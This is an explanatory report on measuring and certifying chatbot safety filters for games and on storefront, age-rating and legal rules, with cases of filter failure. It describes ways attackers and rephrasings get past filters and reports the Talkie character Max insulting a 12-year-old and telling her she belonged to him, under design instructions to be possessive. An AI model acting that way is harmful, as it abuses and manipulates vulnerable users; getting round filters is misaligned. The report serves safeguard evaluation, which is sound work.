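These forecasts are not guaranteed limits. They assume that each new try at a request has the same chance of success as the last, so they don't describe an attacker who learns. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values apply only to the chosen set of requests.

### Very rare replies

Language models choose their words partly at random, so sending the same message repeatedly can eventually produce a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9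 per cent. An automated judge scored the replies, and if it occasionally marked harmless replies as harmful, the figures for 10,000 replies would be inflated.

Generating 10,000 replies for every request is expensive, so the researchers use a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful reply by

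probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely as it would have been under the original. Each harmful reply then counts as a thousandth of a reply, and the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no harmful replies in 500 tries. In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. It requires access to the model's weights, so a studio that rents its model needs the provider's help to use it.

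Small changes in wording can matter more than the number of tries. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. Rephrasing one request raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from 0.02 per cent to 45 per cent. A limit established for one exact message therefore does not apply to other messages with the same meaning.

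A tester can still use such estimates to forecast how likely the worst message in a larger group is to draw a harmful reply. If 99.9 per cent of messages have less than a 1 per cent chance of a harmful reply, the probability that at least one of 1,000 new messages has a chance of 1 per cent or more is again 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent. Angell and colleagues fitted forecasts of this kind to 30 per cent of their rephrased requests and accurately predicted the results for the other 70 per cent. Both sets of requests came from the same source, however, unlike the messages an attacker would send.

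### Choosing a filter by risk control

Testing shows how often an existing filter fails. Risk control is a way to choose a filter's settings so that its miss rate stays below a limit fixed in advance. The simplest version adjusts a threshold, but many filters return only a yes or no. Jawad and colleagues therefore apply risk control to the written instructions of a general language model that acts as a filter. Their basic procedure has five steps:

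1. The developer chooses a tolerated miss rate, such as 30 per cent, and an accepted chance of error, here 10 per cent.
2. The developer splits the labelled examples at random. In the experiments, 20 per cent were for writing instructions, 60 per cent for certification and 20 per cent for a final test.
3. An automatic optimiser writes 20 candidate sets of instructions, using only the first group of examples.
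4. The developer counts how many violations each candidate misses in the certification group and calculates its Clopper–Pearson limit. Any candidate whose limit is above 30 per cent drops out.
5. From the remaining candidates, the developer picks the one that lets through the most acceptable texts. If none remain, the procedure certifies nothing.

Testing several candidates raises the chance that a bad one will pass by luck. If 20 candidates each had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one doing so would be 88 per cent. The researchers therefore divide the accepted chance of error by the number of candidates, which here gives 0.5 per cent for each.

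This correction makes certification harder. One output-filter test had 140 violating examples in its certification group. A developer with a single candidate could certify it at 30 per cent if it missed at most 34 examples. With 20 candidates, each could miss at most 27, or 19 per cent. More examples reduce this penalty. In the other output-filter test, which had 889 violating examples, a candidate could miss about 26 per cent and still pass.

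The two tests covered replies that leaked a confidential system prompt and replies that disclosed private information. The table shows the results on the final test data. CRISP, a second procedure, repeatedly rewrites the instructions.

| Method | Prompt leaks missed | Acceptable replies passed | Private disclosures missed | Acceptable replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised instructions | 17% | 38% | 52% | 100% |
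| ProTeGi, an ordinary optimiser | 15% | 78% | 13% | 93% |
| Basic procedure, certified at 30% | 21% | 78% | 15% | 97% |
| CRISP, certified at 30% | 8% | 60% | 22% | 96% |

All four certified results stayed below 30 per cent. The ordinary optimiser did about as well, so risk control added a guarantee in these tests but did not produce a better filter. The final test for leaks contained only 52 violations. A filter that misses 11 of them has an upper confidence limit of about 33 per cent on its miss rate, so this test could not have confirmed the certificate by itself.

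Rewriting instructions until they pass certification may produce instructions that merely suit the certification examples. CRISP uses certification results to write new instructions, so it keeps those results mostly hidden from the search. It calculates a limit from the training examples and compares it with the limit from the protected examples. If the training limit is more conservative, CRISP returns only the fact that the check succeeded. Otherwise it returns a rounded figure, and the search has to stop after too many failed checks. On tests of input filters, CRISP found a certifiable set of instructions in all 12 settings, while the basic procedure failed in four.

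The researchers also repeated one input-filter experiment on 50 random splits of the data. At a tolerated miss rate of 20 per cent, CRISP certified a filter in 49 of them, and all 49 filters stayed within the limit on test data. At 30 per cent, all 50 stayed within the limit. Certificates can still be wrong, because their confidence levels allow some chance of error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies risk control to structured outputs such as data records. With an accepted chance of error of 20 per cent, 3 of 89 certificates were wrong.

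A miss rate of 30 per cent would be too high for most products. If the warlord breaks a rule 20,000 times a month, a filter certified at that rate could let 6,000 violations through. Certifying a miss rate of 1 per cent with 20 candidate filters would take at least 528 violating examples, and with only 528 the chosen filter would have to catch them all.

Jawad and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover adaptive attackers. A change in the mix of attacks, the users or the filtering model can also invalidate it. They did test filters against an attacker who could send up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. Filters from two ordinary optimisers eventually let through 80 per cent of the attacks, while a CRISP filter certified at 10 per cent let through no more than 7 per cent. But with only 30 attacks, the CRISP filter's true rate could be nearly 20 per cent. With the same underlying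 model, CRISP's filter at the 10 per cent setting also blocked 42 per cent of acceptable texts in the main experiment.

### Guaranteed minimums for one prompt

All the certificates so far depend on sampling, so they carry a small chance of error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit without sampling error, but it is a lower limit. It proves that a model produces harmful replies to a particular prompt at least a certain share of the time.

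A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies would give the exact chance of harm, but there are far too many possible replies to check. The method therefore searches for likely harmful replies, using the model's activations as a guide. If it finds two with probabilities of 3 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million, the true chance of harm must be at least 4 in 10 million. This minimum is still correct if the search misses other harmful replies, though it is lower than a better search would give.

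The researchers gave this search and ordinary sampling the same budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 10 to 100 replies. Sampling found nothing harmful. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that the chance of a harmful reply was at least about 4 in 10 million, while the upper limit, which still came from Clopper–Pearson, was 5 per cent. The true chance could therefore lie anywhere between two limits that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Turning down the model's randomness setting reduced the proven minimum for that prompt by a factor of about a trillion.

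A guaranteed minimum for the rate of harmful replies can disprove a safety claim but can't support one, because a low minimum might only mean that the search failed to find the harmful replies. For one prompt, the minimum reached 1.3 in a million, which would refute a promise that fewer than one reply in a million to that prompt is harmful.

The result is also only as reliable as the check that decides what is harmful, which in three of the experiments was a list of three terms. The method works only if a reply with a harmful beginning stays harmful however it ends. This is true when a slur is forbidden in any context, but not when a rule lets a character quote an insult in order to reject it.

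### Proofs about a classifier's final layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to prove that a classifier will catch every text in a region of harmful texts, including untested ones. Proofs about an entire language model are usually too imprecise to be useful, so the researchers consider only its final layer. This layer receives the text as a list of numbers *x* and computes a score from *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant.

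The researchers collect these lists for known harmful texts and draw a box around them. If the *i*th number ranges from *l_i* to *u_i* within the box, the lowest possible value of *w* · *x* + *b* is

min(*w_1* *l_1*, *w_1* *u_1*) + min(*w_2* *l_2*, *w_2* *u_2*) + … + *b*.

If even this value corresponds to a score above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. The calculation is exact and fast.

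Every box failed for all three classifiers the researchers had trained to recognise toxic text. One of the three, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test and wrongly flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones. A failed box doesn't prove that an attack exists, because its worst point may not correspond to any real text. But the researchers found that the classifiers gave very low scores to some of the 10,000 harmful texts used to build the boxes. A single box around all 10,000 was therefore bound to fail, and its failure adds little to what those low scores had already shown.

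The researchers also tried a weaker guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful texts and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. A classifier based on GPT-2 would flag 90 per cent, the Llama one 80 per cent and one based on BERT, an older language model, 55 per cent. In the ordinary test, they caught 85, 100 and 86 per cent of harmful texts respectively. The large gaps for Llama and BERT suggest that the fitted distributions describe real texts only roughly.

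Lowering the threshold raised the figure for BERT to 100 per cent, but the classifier then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts, far too many for a game. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of harm in the examples, so a classifier verified on toxic text isn't certified for sexual content or for a warlord character who discusses his own programming.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

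Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a limit that holds whatever the user writes. The limit relies on a small "guide" model that never receives the user's message. The developer trains the guide only on text from the product's subject, such as medical answers or, for the warlord, fantasy dialogue, so off-topic text is very improbable under the guide.

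The main model writes a reply *y* to a prompt *x*, and the system compares the reply's probability under the two models. It accepts the reply only if

*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

*L* is the main model's probability, *G* is the guide's, *N* is the length of the reply in tokens, and *k* controls how strict the comparison is. If the reply fails, the system can try again, up to *T* times in all, before it declines to answer. On each try, the system can return a given reply with a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). Over all the tries, the probability that it returns that reply is therefore at most

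2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*).

The prompt doesn't appear in this formula, so no wording of the prompt can raise the limit. Suppose the warlord's reply has 20 tokens, *k* is 2 and the system makes only one try. If the guide gives each token of a threat about burning villages a probability of 1/4, the limit is 2^40 × (1/4)^20 = 1, which is no restriction. If the guide gives each token of tax advice a probability of 1/100, the limit is about 10^−28.

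Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. When the settings rejected 10 per cent of on-topic replies, at least 95 per cent of the off-topic replies in each test had a limit below 1 in 10 billion. In the medical test, getting the limit below 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic reply in the sample required rejecting 15 per cent of good answers. The system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent with the limit at 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7 per cent at 1 in 10 billion. If the warlord's game lost 15 per cent of its good replies, players would miss about 3 million lines a month.

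Each limit applies to one exact reply, not to the total chance of going off topic. If ten words in a forbidden sentence each had one interchangeable alternative, the sentence would have 2^10, or 1,024, versions. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each, the combined limit would be about 1 per cent. The number of possible off-topic replies is far larger, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't add up the limits for all of them. They check only a sample, so an attacker could look outside it for forbidden replies that the guide rates as likely.

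The guide also measures how probable a text is, not what it means, which is how the method avoids the impossibility results about filtering by meaning. Emde and colleagues note that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. In the warlord's game, the method might work well against tax advice or talk about computers, because the words used for those topics are rare in fantasy dialogue. It would work badly against gore, which may use the same words as a permitted battle scene.

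The studio would also need the main model's probabilities for its own replies, and many providers don't supply them. Jawad and colleagues report that Anthropic's interface for Claude has no option to return them and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

### What each guarantee covers

A storefront that receives a certificate can use the following table to check whether it covers the risk in question.

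| Guarantee | What it bounds | Over which inputs | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three or Clopper–Pearson | The highest plausible failure rate | Conversations like those in the random sample | Changed traffic, model or filter; tests that aren't independent; violations the readers missed |
| Certificate for simulated attacks | The chance of a harmful answer in a conversation | Conversations that a specified program generates | An attacker who uses a different procedure; a changed model |
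| Risk control | The filter's miss rate | Violating texts like the labelled examples | Adaptive attackers; changed traffic; a changed filtering model |
| Guaranteed minimum for a prompt | The lowest possible chance of a harmful reply | One exact prompt | A faulty check for harm; a changed model or randomness setting |
| Proof about the final layer | The lowest score the classifier can give | Texts whose internal representation falls inside the box | Harm outside the box; retraining |
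| Domain certification | The chance of one exact reply | Every prompt | A changed guide or setting; treating the limit as a total over all forbidden replies |

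## What storefronts, ratings boards and the law ask for

The large storefronts' published rules require studios to provide declarations about the product, access for reviewers and, in most cases, a way for users to complain. They don't require a certified limit on a filter's failures, though a storefront could ask for one. Ratings boards also rely on declarations, and most legal duties fall on the company that makes or runs a chatbot.

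### Steam's survey and review

Developers' answers about general content in Steam's Content Survey produce age ratings for several regional boards. Developers also have to disclose any use of generative AI and any mature content, even if that content is unused in the game's files. Valve then compares the answers with the game and its store page.

Like any other game, one with live-generated content may contain nothing illegal or infringing and must match its marketing. The question about guardrails covers only those meant "to ensure it's not generating illegal content". Most of what a parent might object to in the warlord's game is legal, so the studio could answer this question fully by describing a filter against child sexual abuse material, without mentioning gore or swearing. The studio has to describe those under mature content, where it must predict what its filter will let through.

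A description of guardrails does not show how well they work, and it may leave out how strictly the filter is set. Valve's reviewers can play the game, but they see only a sample of its dialogue. Suppose the model writes sexual content in 0.07 per cent of replies, the rate OpenAI predicts for GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat. In 10,000 replies, a reviewer would expect about 7 violations with the filter off and 0.7 with a filter that misses 10 per cent of them. The reviewer would almost certainly see a violation with the filter off, but would see none about half the time with the imperfect filter. In 100 replies, a more realistic number, the reviewer would see no violations more than nine times in ten, even with the filter off.

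After approval, the developer can change the survey only by contacting Steam Support, explaining what is new and telling a tester how to reach it. That works well for a new level, but the warlord's dialogue can change when the provider updates the model or the studio adjusts a threshold, and the developer then has no particular place to send a tester. Valve's documentation doesn't mention such changes.

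Players can report a game for legal violations or other problems, and Valve's staff assess the reports. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* also describes a button in the Steam overlay, a menu that opens on top of a running game, for reporting illegal content that the game's AI has generated. Reports are more likely to reveal accidents than successful attacks, because a player who deliberately prompted the warlord to produce a sex scene has no reason to report it.

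Valve revised the AI part of its form in January 2026. Developers now have to disclose pre-made AI content only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", so a studio doesn't have to report that its programmers used a coding assistant. The requirement to describe guardrails for live-generated content stayed the same.

Adults-only sexual material is one kind of live-generated content that Valve refuses outright. Valve says its review of such material is meant to enforce legal limits, respect developers' creative freedom and meet customers' expectations. Live generation could undermine these aims, and Valve considers the legal and customer risks too great "at this time". It accepts adult games whose content reviewers can examine before release. Valve's explanation concerns games that are meant to be sexual, so it is unclear how it would treat a fantasy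 game in which players can talk the villain into a sex scene.

### Apple, Google Play, Xbox and user-made games

Apple has experts review every app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require the developer to provide full access, including a demo account if the app has a login, and to keep any servers the app needs running during the review. A reviewer can thus talk to the warlord, though the same sampling limits apply. The developer is responsible for everything in the app, including software from other companies, so the studio would still be responsible if its supplier's filter failed. This responsibility also covers chatbots that the app offers but that are not in its code.

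Apple requires apps with user-generated content to have a method for filtering objectionable material, a way to report it and a way to block abusive users. Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* that Apple strengthened this rule on 16 October 2026. According to Apple's news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, apps must now proactively prevent and remove intimate images of people who have not consented, including AI-generated ones. Developers who lack adequate safeguards, or don't fix violations after a warning, risk removal from the store. The new wording concerns images, so it doesn't settle whether a game character's written replies count as user-generated content.

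A second October rule forbids developers to misrepresent an app during review and then change what it does. Apple was responding to a real problem. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake generator only after installation. The rule is harder to enforce against text generated while the app runs, because a studio could loosen the warlord's instructions on its own server without sending Apple a new version to inspect.

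Apple had already changed its guidelines in June. According to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple can remove an app from the store if its developer has no plan for dealing with content violations. Apple can therefore act on a developer's poor response to a failure without first measuring how often the filter fails.

Google Play's policy on generated content, *AI-Generated Content*, requires developers to prevent their apps from generating restricted material and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Developers should also use those reports to improve their filters. The policy sets no test or maximum error rate. The reporting requirement is the easiest to check, and an app with a poor filter can still meet it.

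Google explains that the policy covers chatbots whose conversation is "a central feature of the app". That description fits a game built around talking to a warlord, but it is less clear whether it fits a game in which one shopkeeper chats with customers. The second game could still be covered, because Google's list of covered apps is not exhaustive. Apps violate the policy if, for example, they encourage self-harm, facilitate bullying or exist mainly for sexual gratification. Google (2024) warns developers that it may reject or remove apps that do so.

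Live-generated dialogue can easily fall between the categories in console rules. Xbox (2026) defines user-generated content as something that a player produces and that other people can see online. The warlord's replies don't fit this definition, because a model produces them and only one player sees them. For content that does fit, the developer must provide a reporting tool, proactive detection such as a text filter, or both, and must be ready to remove high-risk illegal content at Microsoft's request.

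Xbox testers get a complete game, and any outside service it needs has to work throughout certification. A separate set of rules is more relevant to the warlord. Microsoft's *Store Policies and Code of Conduct* defines its store to include the Xbox Store, and Neowin's *Microsoft Store policies updated with new rules on generative AI* describes a section on live generative AI. That section aims to make clear how an app uses the technology and what kind of output it produces, so it too concerns disclosure.

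Platforms for user-made games, such as Roblox, are both distributors and developers. Apple treats the games inside such an app as user-generated content and requires the platform to moderate them, let users identify content that exceeds the app's age rating, and restrict minors' access using their verified or declared age. The platform is in a better position to do this than Valve, because it can put its own filter between a game and its players. Roblox has built such a filter, while Valve depends on whatever filter each studio has installed.

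| Place of sale | What the developer declares | What reviewers can examine | What users can report | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Mature content, live-generated AI and its guardrails | The game and its store page, compared with the survey | Legal violations and other problems, including illegal AI output | Breaking the content rules, even if the survey disclosed the content |
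| Apple's App Store | Age-rating answers and new functions | The whole app, with its servers running | Offensive user-generated content | Inadequate safeguards, violations left unfixed, hidden functions |
| Google Play | Age-rating answers | The app's compliance with store policy | Offensive AI-generated content, from inside the app | Generating restricted content |
| Xbox | Age rating and use of live generative AI | The complete game and its outside services | Harmful player-made content, unless the game detects it proactively | Illegal player-made content that the developer has not removed |
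| User-made games inside an iPhone app | Content above the app's age rating | The app that hosts the games | Offensive content, to the platform | Failure to moderate |

None of these rules requires a developer to state the filter's threshold, its miss rate or how a judge scored the tests. On Google Play, users' reports about AI output go to the developer, so the store may not learn of repeated failures unless someone also contacts Google.

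### Age ratings from a questionnaire

Age ratings usually begin with the developer's own answers too. ESRB's *Ratings* describes the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which ratings boards from several regions founded in 2013. A developer of a downloadable game or app fills in one questionnaire and receives ratings suited to each region. Participating stores include those of Microsoft, Nintendo, PlayStation and Google. ESRB ratings are voluntary in principle, but all the console makers require them.

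Boards use questionnaires because there are so many games. PEGI (2026), the ratings board for most of Europe, counts several tens of thousands of games on console stores, several hundred thousand on mobile stores and several million on platforms for user-made games. Steam and Apple's iPhone store use their own questionnaires instead of PEGI ratings.

A questionnaire works well for a scripted game because the developer can look up the answers. The warlord's studio knows only what instructions it gave the model and how the filter did in tests. Suppose the studio has to answer yes or no to whether its game contains sexual content, and about 1,400 of the 20 million monthly replies are sexual and get past the filter. Answering "no" would be false, but "yes" leaves out how often the filter fails, so a fantasy game in which about 1 in 14,000 replies is sexual and reaches players would be described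 the same way as a game written to be sexual.

PEGI broadened its criteria in June 2026 to include risks that come from how people play. RPC's *PEGI updates age ratings and interactive risk criteria for video games* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new minimum ratings:

| Feature | Minimum or default rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for returning to the game | PEGI 7 |
| Penalties for not returning | PEGI 12 |
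| Offers limited by time or quantity | PEGI 12 |
| Paid random items | PEGI 16, in some cases 18 |
| Purchases linked to blockchain | PEGI 18 |
| Unrestricted communication between players | PEGI 18 |

AI dialogue is not on the list. The closest item is communication between players. A game is rated PEGI 18 if strangers can send a child anything they like and there are no blocking or reporting tools. This new criterion doesn't apply when a model writes the same messages, although the older rules on sexual or violent content still do. The criterion also depends only on whether safety tools exist, not on how well they work.

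PEGI can correct ratings after a game's release. Its administrators can review IARC ratings and change them manually, and since October the board has been reclassifying some existing games. ESRB can fine publishers up to $1 million for breaking its guidelines. These fines are better suited to a publisher that hid a scene from the raters than to one that could not have known what a model would later write.

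ESRB's guide to its ratings doesn't mention AI dialogue either. A warning would fit naturally under "Interactive Elements", which ESRB introduced in 2013 and which a rating can list alongside the age category and content descriptions. Parents would learn from it that a game generates its dialogue live, and nobody would have to predict the dialogue, but they would not learn how good the filter is.

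Apple has gone further. Since 16 November 2026, its age-rating form has asked whether an app includes dating between real people or a virtual companion that engages the user in romantic or sexual content. If it does, the app is rated at least 18+. Developers of all apps have to answer by 12 January 2027. The question doesn't mention AI, but it clearly covers many AI companions. It would also cover a warlord character that the studio designed to court the player. It is less clear whether it covers a character who does so only after a jailbreak, which is the case where the rating depends on the filter. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) similarly restricted minors' access to apps with dating, matchmaking or real-money gambling, but didn't list virtual companions.

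### A test of self-declared ratings

The best recent evidence on these declarations comes from apps that generate images. For *Broken Promises* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group, created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with Apple and two with Google. One account in each pair had parental controls that limited it to apps rated suitable for 13 and required a parent to approve every download. The group searched for 14 terms, such as "face swap" and "AI video generator", and downloaded the first 15 apps in each set of results. It tested the apps by uploading AI-generated images of clothed women and asking the apps to undress them.

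The stores blocked the most obvious search terms, such as "nudify", but the accounts could still get 135 apps that the group classified as nudify apps. Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report on the test, says that the accounts with parental controls downloaded 24 from Apple and 51 from Google. One face-swapping app was rated 4+, although its advertisement showed a sex act. Another, rated 9+, opened with a picture of a topless woman on a bus.

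The controls relied on ratings that developers largely supplied themselves. If a developer said an app suited 13-year-olds, the app passed, however carefully the parent had set the limit. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported finding an app that Google Play rated 13+ and Apple rated 9+. The app's terms of service prohibited sexual content, but it turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a topless video without blocking the request. Written descriptions of guardrails could similarly mislead stores that accept them.

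The figure of 135 is open to dispute. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that it includes apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie. Apple objected that some of the apps were mainstream editing tools that couldn't undress anyone. The researchers also chose search terms likely to turn up such apps, so the test can't show what share of all ratings is wrong. But a 4+ rating for an app with pornographic advertising is plainly an error, whatever the correct count.

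Errors in rating live dialogue would be much harder to find. The researchers could expose an image app by uploading one photograph, while a tester of the warlord's game might need thousands of replies or a skilled attack to get a single violation. But many of these image apps were probably built to do what the stores forbid, and a studio trying to keep its game clean has less reason to give false answers. The test is strong evidence that stores don't verify ratings reliably, and weaker evidence about how honest most developers are.

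Apple removed 25 of the apps during the research and Google removed six, but copies already on the test phones kept working. A storefront that delists a game may therefore leave existing players with full access, whereas the warlord's studio could switch off a game that depends on a rented model.

### What the law requires of a distributor

The EU's AI Act defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market, which could plausibly include a storefront. However, the distributor duties in Article 24 apply only to high-risk systems. A distributor of such a system must check that it carries the CE marking and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions, and must hold it back if there is reason to think it breaks the rules. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not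 ordinary chatbots or game characters.

Article 50 of the Act applies to ordinary chat products. It requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty covers disclosure by the provider, so it does not require a storefront to check the filter. It does affect the warlord, whose role requires him never to admit that he is a computer program. The studio should tell players outside the story that he is one.

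The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect even if nobody was careless. Damage means death, injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property or loss of private data. A slur or an unwanted sex scene does not count as damage by itself. If a child was injured after a character encouraged self-harm, the family could have a claim, but would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts may presume either one when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

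A distributor is rarely the first business held liable. If no liable business in the EU can be found, the injured person can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace that presents a product so that an average customer would believe the marketplace itself supplies it. The directive therefore gives a storefront a strong reason to know each studio's identity and location, but a much weaker reason to find out how the studio's filter works.

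Australia regulates app stores more directly, through an industry code that its online safety regulator registered in September 2025. The code requires stores to use age checks to keep minors away from apps rated for adults only. Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to establish users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app and pass the user's age group to developers. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, before it took effect. iDrop News' *Apple’s New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps* links some of Apple's rules on age limits to such state laws. All these measures depend on accurate ratings, because even a perfect age check would let a 13-year-old download an app that its developer had wrongly rated 9+.

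California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires the operator to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and to direct users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images, and must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human. These duties make sense only for the company that runs the chatbot, although the law defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state, which read literally might include a store. New York has a similar law.

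The Californian law exempts a video game character if it is limited to replies about the game and is unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. A studio would rely on its instructions and filter to meet this condition. If "unable" means that no player can ever get past the instructions and filter, the results on jailbreaks suggest that almost no character driven by a language model qualifies. A court might settle for reasonable precautions, in which case evidence of how the studio had tested its filter would become important.

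### Light or heavy duties

The most obvious argument for asking little of stores is the number of apps they review. Apple reports that in one year it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers. Stores would need many more skilled people to test every AI product, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever a studio or its supplier changed the model or filter. Stores also lack access to filters that run on other companies' servers.

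Small developers would bear much of the cost. Even simple paperwork can be a burden. Simons (2026) reports in *New Play Store requirements force app developers to publish their addresses online* that Google requires developers who offer apps in Europe and the UK to publish a phone number and physical address, even if they work alone from home. Google doesn't accept a PO box, and at least one developer was considering renting an office. An independent test of a filter would cost far more. A large studio could absorb that, but a two-person team might drop AI dialogue or leave the store. Tim Sweeney, who heads Epic Games, opposes even AI labels in stores because he expects nearly all future games to involve AI. That argument has some force for pre-made art, but not for live dialogue, which carries a risk that most games don't have.

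Those who want heavier duties reply that stores profit from harmful apps and act mainly under pressure. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, makes this case for the campaign group UltraViolet. She says Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from these apps, but the Tech Transparency Project's report gives that figure as the apps' own worldwide revenue, of which a store receives only a share. The figure also includes revenue from the disputed apps. The timing of the stores' actions supports her argument better. Apple announced its October rules three days after the group asked for comment. After an earlier report by the Tech Transparency Project, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, describes removals in July that followed legal action against Apple.

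A store can also improve a product without understanding how its guardrails work. According to *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a report on the new rules by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Apple warned xAI early in 2026 that it would remove the Grok app if the company kept allowing sexual deepfakes. Apple approved the app's update only after xAI added protections. Apple didn't need to know Grok's miss rate to insist on this, and xAI bore the expense.

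The arguments about scale and access are therefore strong against requiring stores to guarantee every filter, but much weaker against requiring them to investigate credible reports and demand a remedy. Acting on reports would place no burden on an honest two-person studio until something went wrong. But it would also leave the first victims unprotected, which is hard to accept for a children's game. A store has good reason to ask for evidence before releasing such products, even if it requires nothing similar for a strategy game for adults.

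## Failures in products already on sale

In 2025 and 2026, guardrails failed publicly in a companion app, a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, a talking teddy bear and a Darth Vader character that spoke with Fortnite players. The four cases differ in which part failed, who noticed and how fast the seller reacted.

The failures also differ in what the user was trying to do. In an ordinary failure, the user gets forbidden output without trying to defeat the guardrails, while an adversarial failure involves someone looking for a way past them. Some cases fall in between, such as a child who openly asks for something the rules forbid and gets it.

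### Talkie

Talkie lets users create AI characters and chat with them, often romantically. The Chinese company MiniMax runs it through Subsup, a Singapore subsidiary. The app had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Apple removed it worldwide in November, after Australia's ABC and the UK's Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected accounts of characters sending sexual and abusive messages to children.

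A 12-year-old girl using the AI chat app Talkie asked a character called Max for the harshest words he knew. Max called her useless and told her she would never amount to anything. When she wrote that he had made her cry, he apologised, praised her looks and said she belonged to him. Her mother found the conversation on New Year's Eve 2024. *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Talkie's own rules forbade its characters to bully or humiliate minors.

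The girl asked for insults without any disguise or trick. An exchange classifier would have had her request and the reply, but not her age, the only other important fact. Without it, a filter might reasonably treat the insults as a game between an adult and a fictional character.

Another mother, in the United States, learned that her 13-year-old daughter was role-playing sexual scenes with the app's characters every day. The girl and her 10-year-old sister used a spare phone and deleted the app after each session so their parents wouldn't find it.

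Talkie's design may have contributed as much as any gap in its filtering. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) describes company documents that set the aim to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users. MiniMax told its engineers to penalise chatbots in testing if they couldn't keep a conversation going. Code that the company published told characters to be "close, protective, and possessive", so a filter in such a product has to block behaviour that the developer's own instructions encourage. It is unclear whether Max ran on those instructions, but his claim that the girl belonged to him fits them.

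The app also suggested replies for users to send. An Australian newspaper report, reproduced by the Australian Psychological Society, found that these suggestions steered users towards flirtatious or emotionally charged conversation. A child who accepted them could therefore drift towards a forbidden subject. A guardrail that looks for users steering the conversation that way would miss cases where the app does the steering.

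The published accounts don't show whether a filter missed these messages, applied rules meant for adults or wasn't running. It is much clearer that the age check failed. Users reported their own ages, and a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that around 50,000 Australians aged 10 to 17 had used Talkie. In the UK, about 3 per cent of children aged 8 to 14 visited it in one month, according to research by the communications regulator, Ofcom, cited by 凤凰网.

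### Talkie's conflicting age limits

News reports give different age ratings for Talkie, mostly because there were several limits:

| Where the limit appeared | Age |
|---|---|
| Apple's listing for the original app, 2024 | 17+ |
| Apple's listing for its replacement, Talkie Lab, 2026 | 18+ |
| Google Play, according to Reuters | 18+ |
| Google Play in the United States, 28 November 2026 | Teen |
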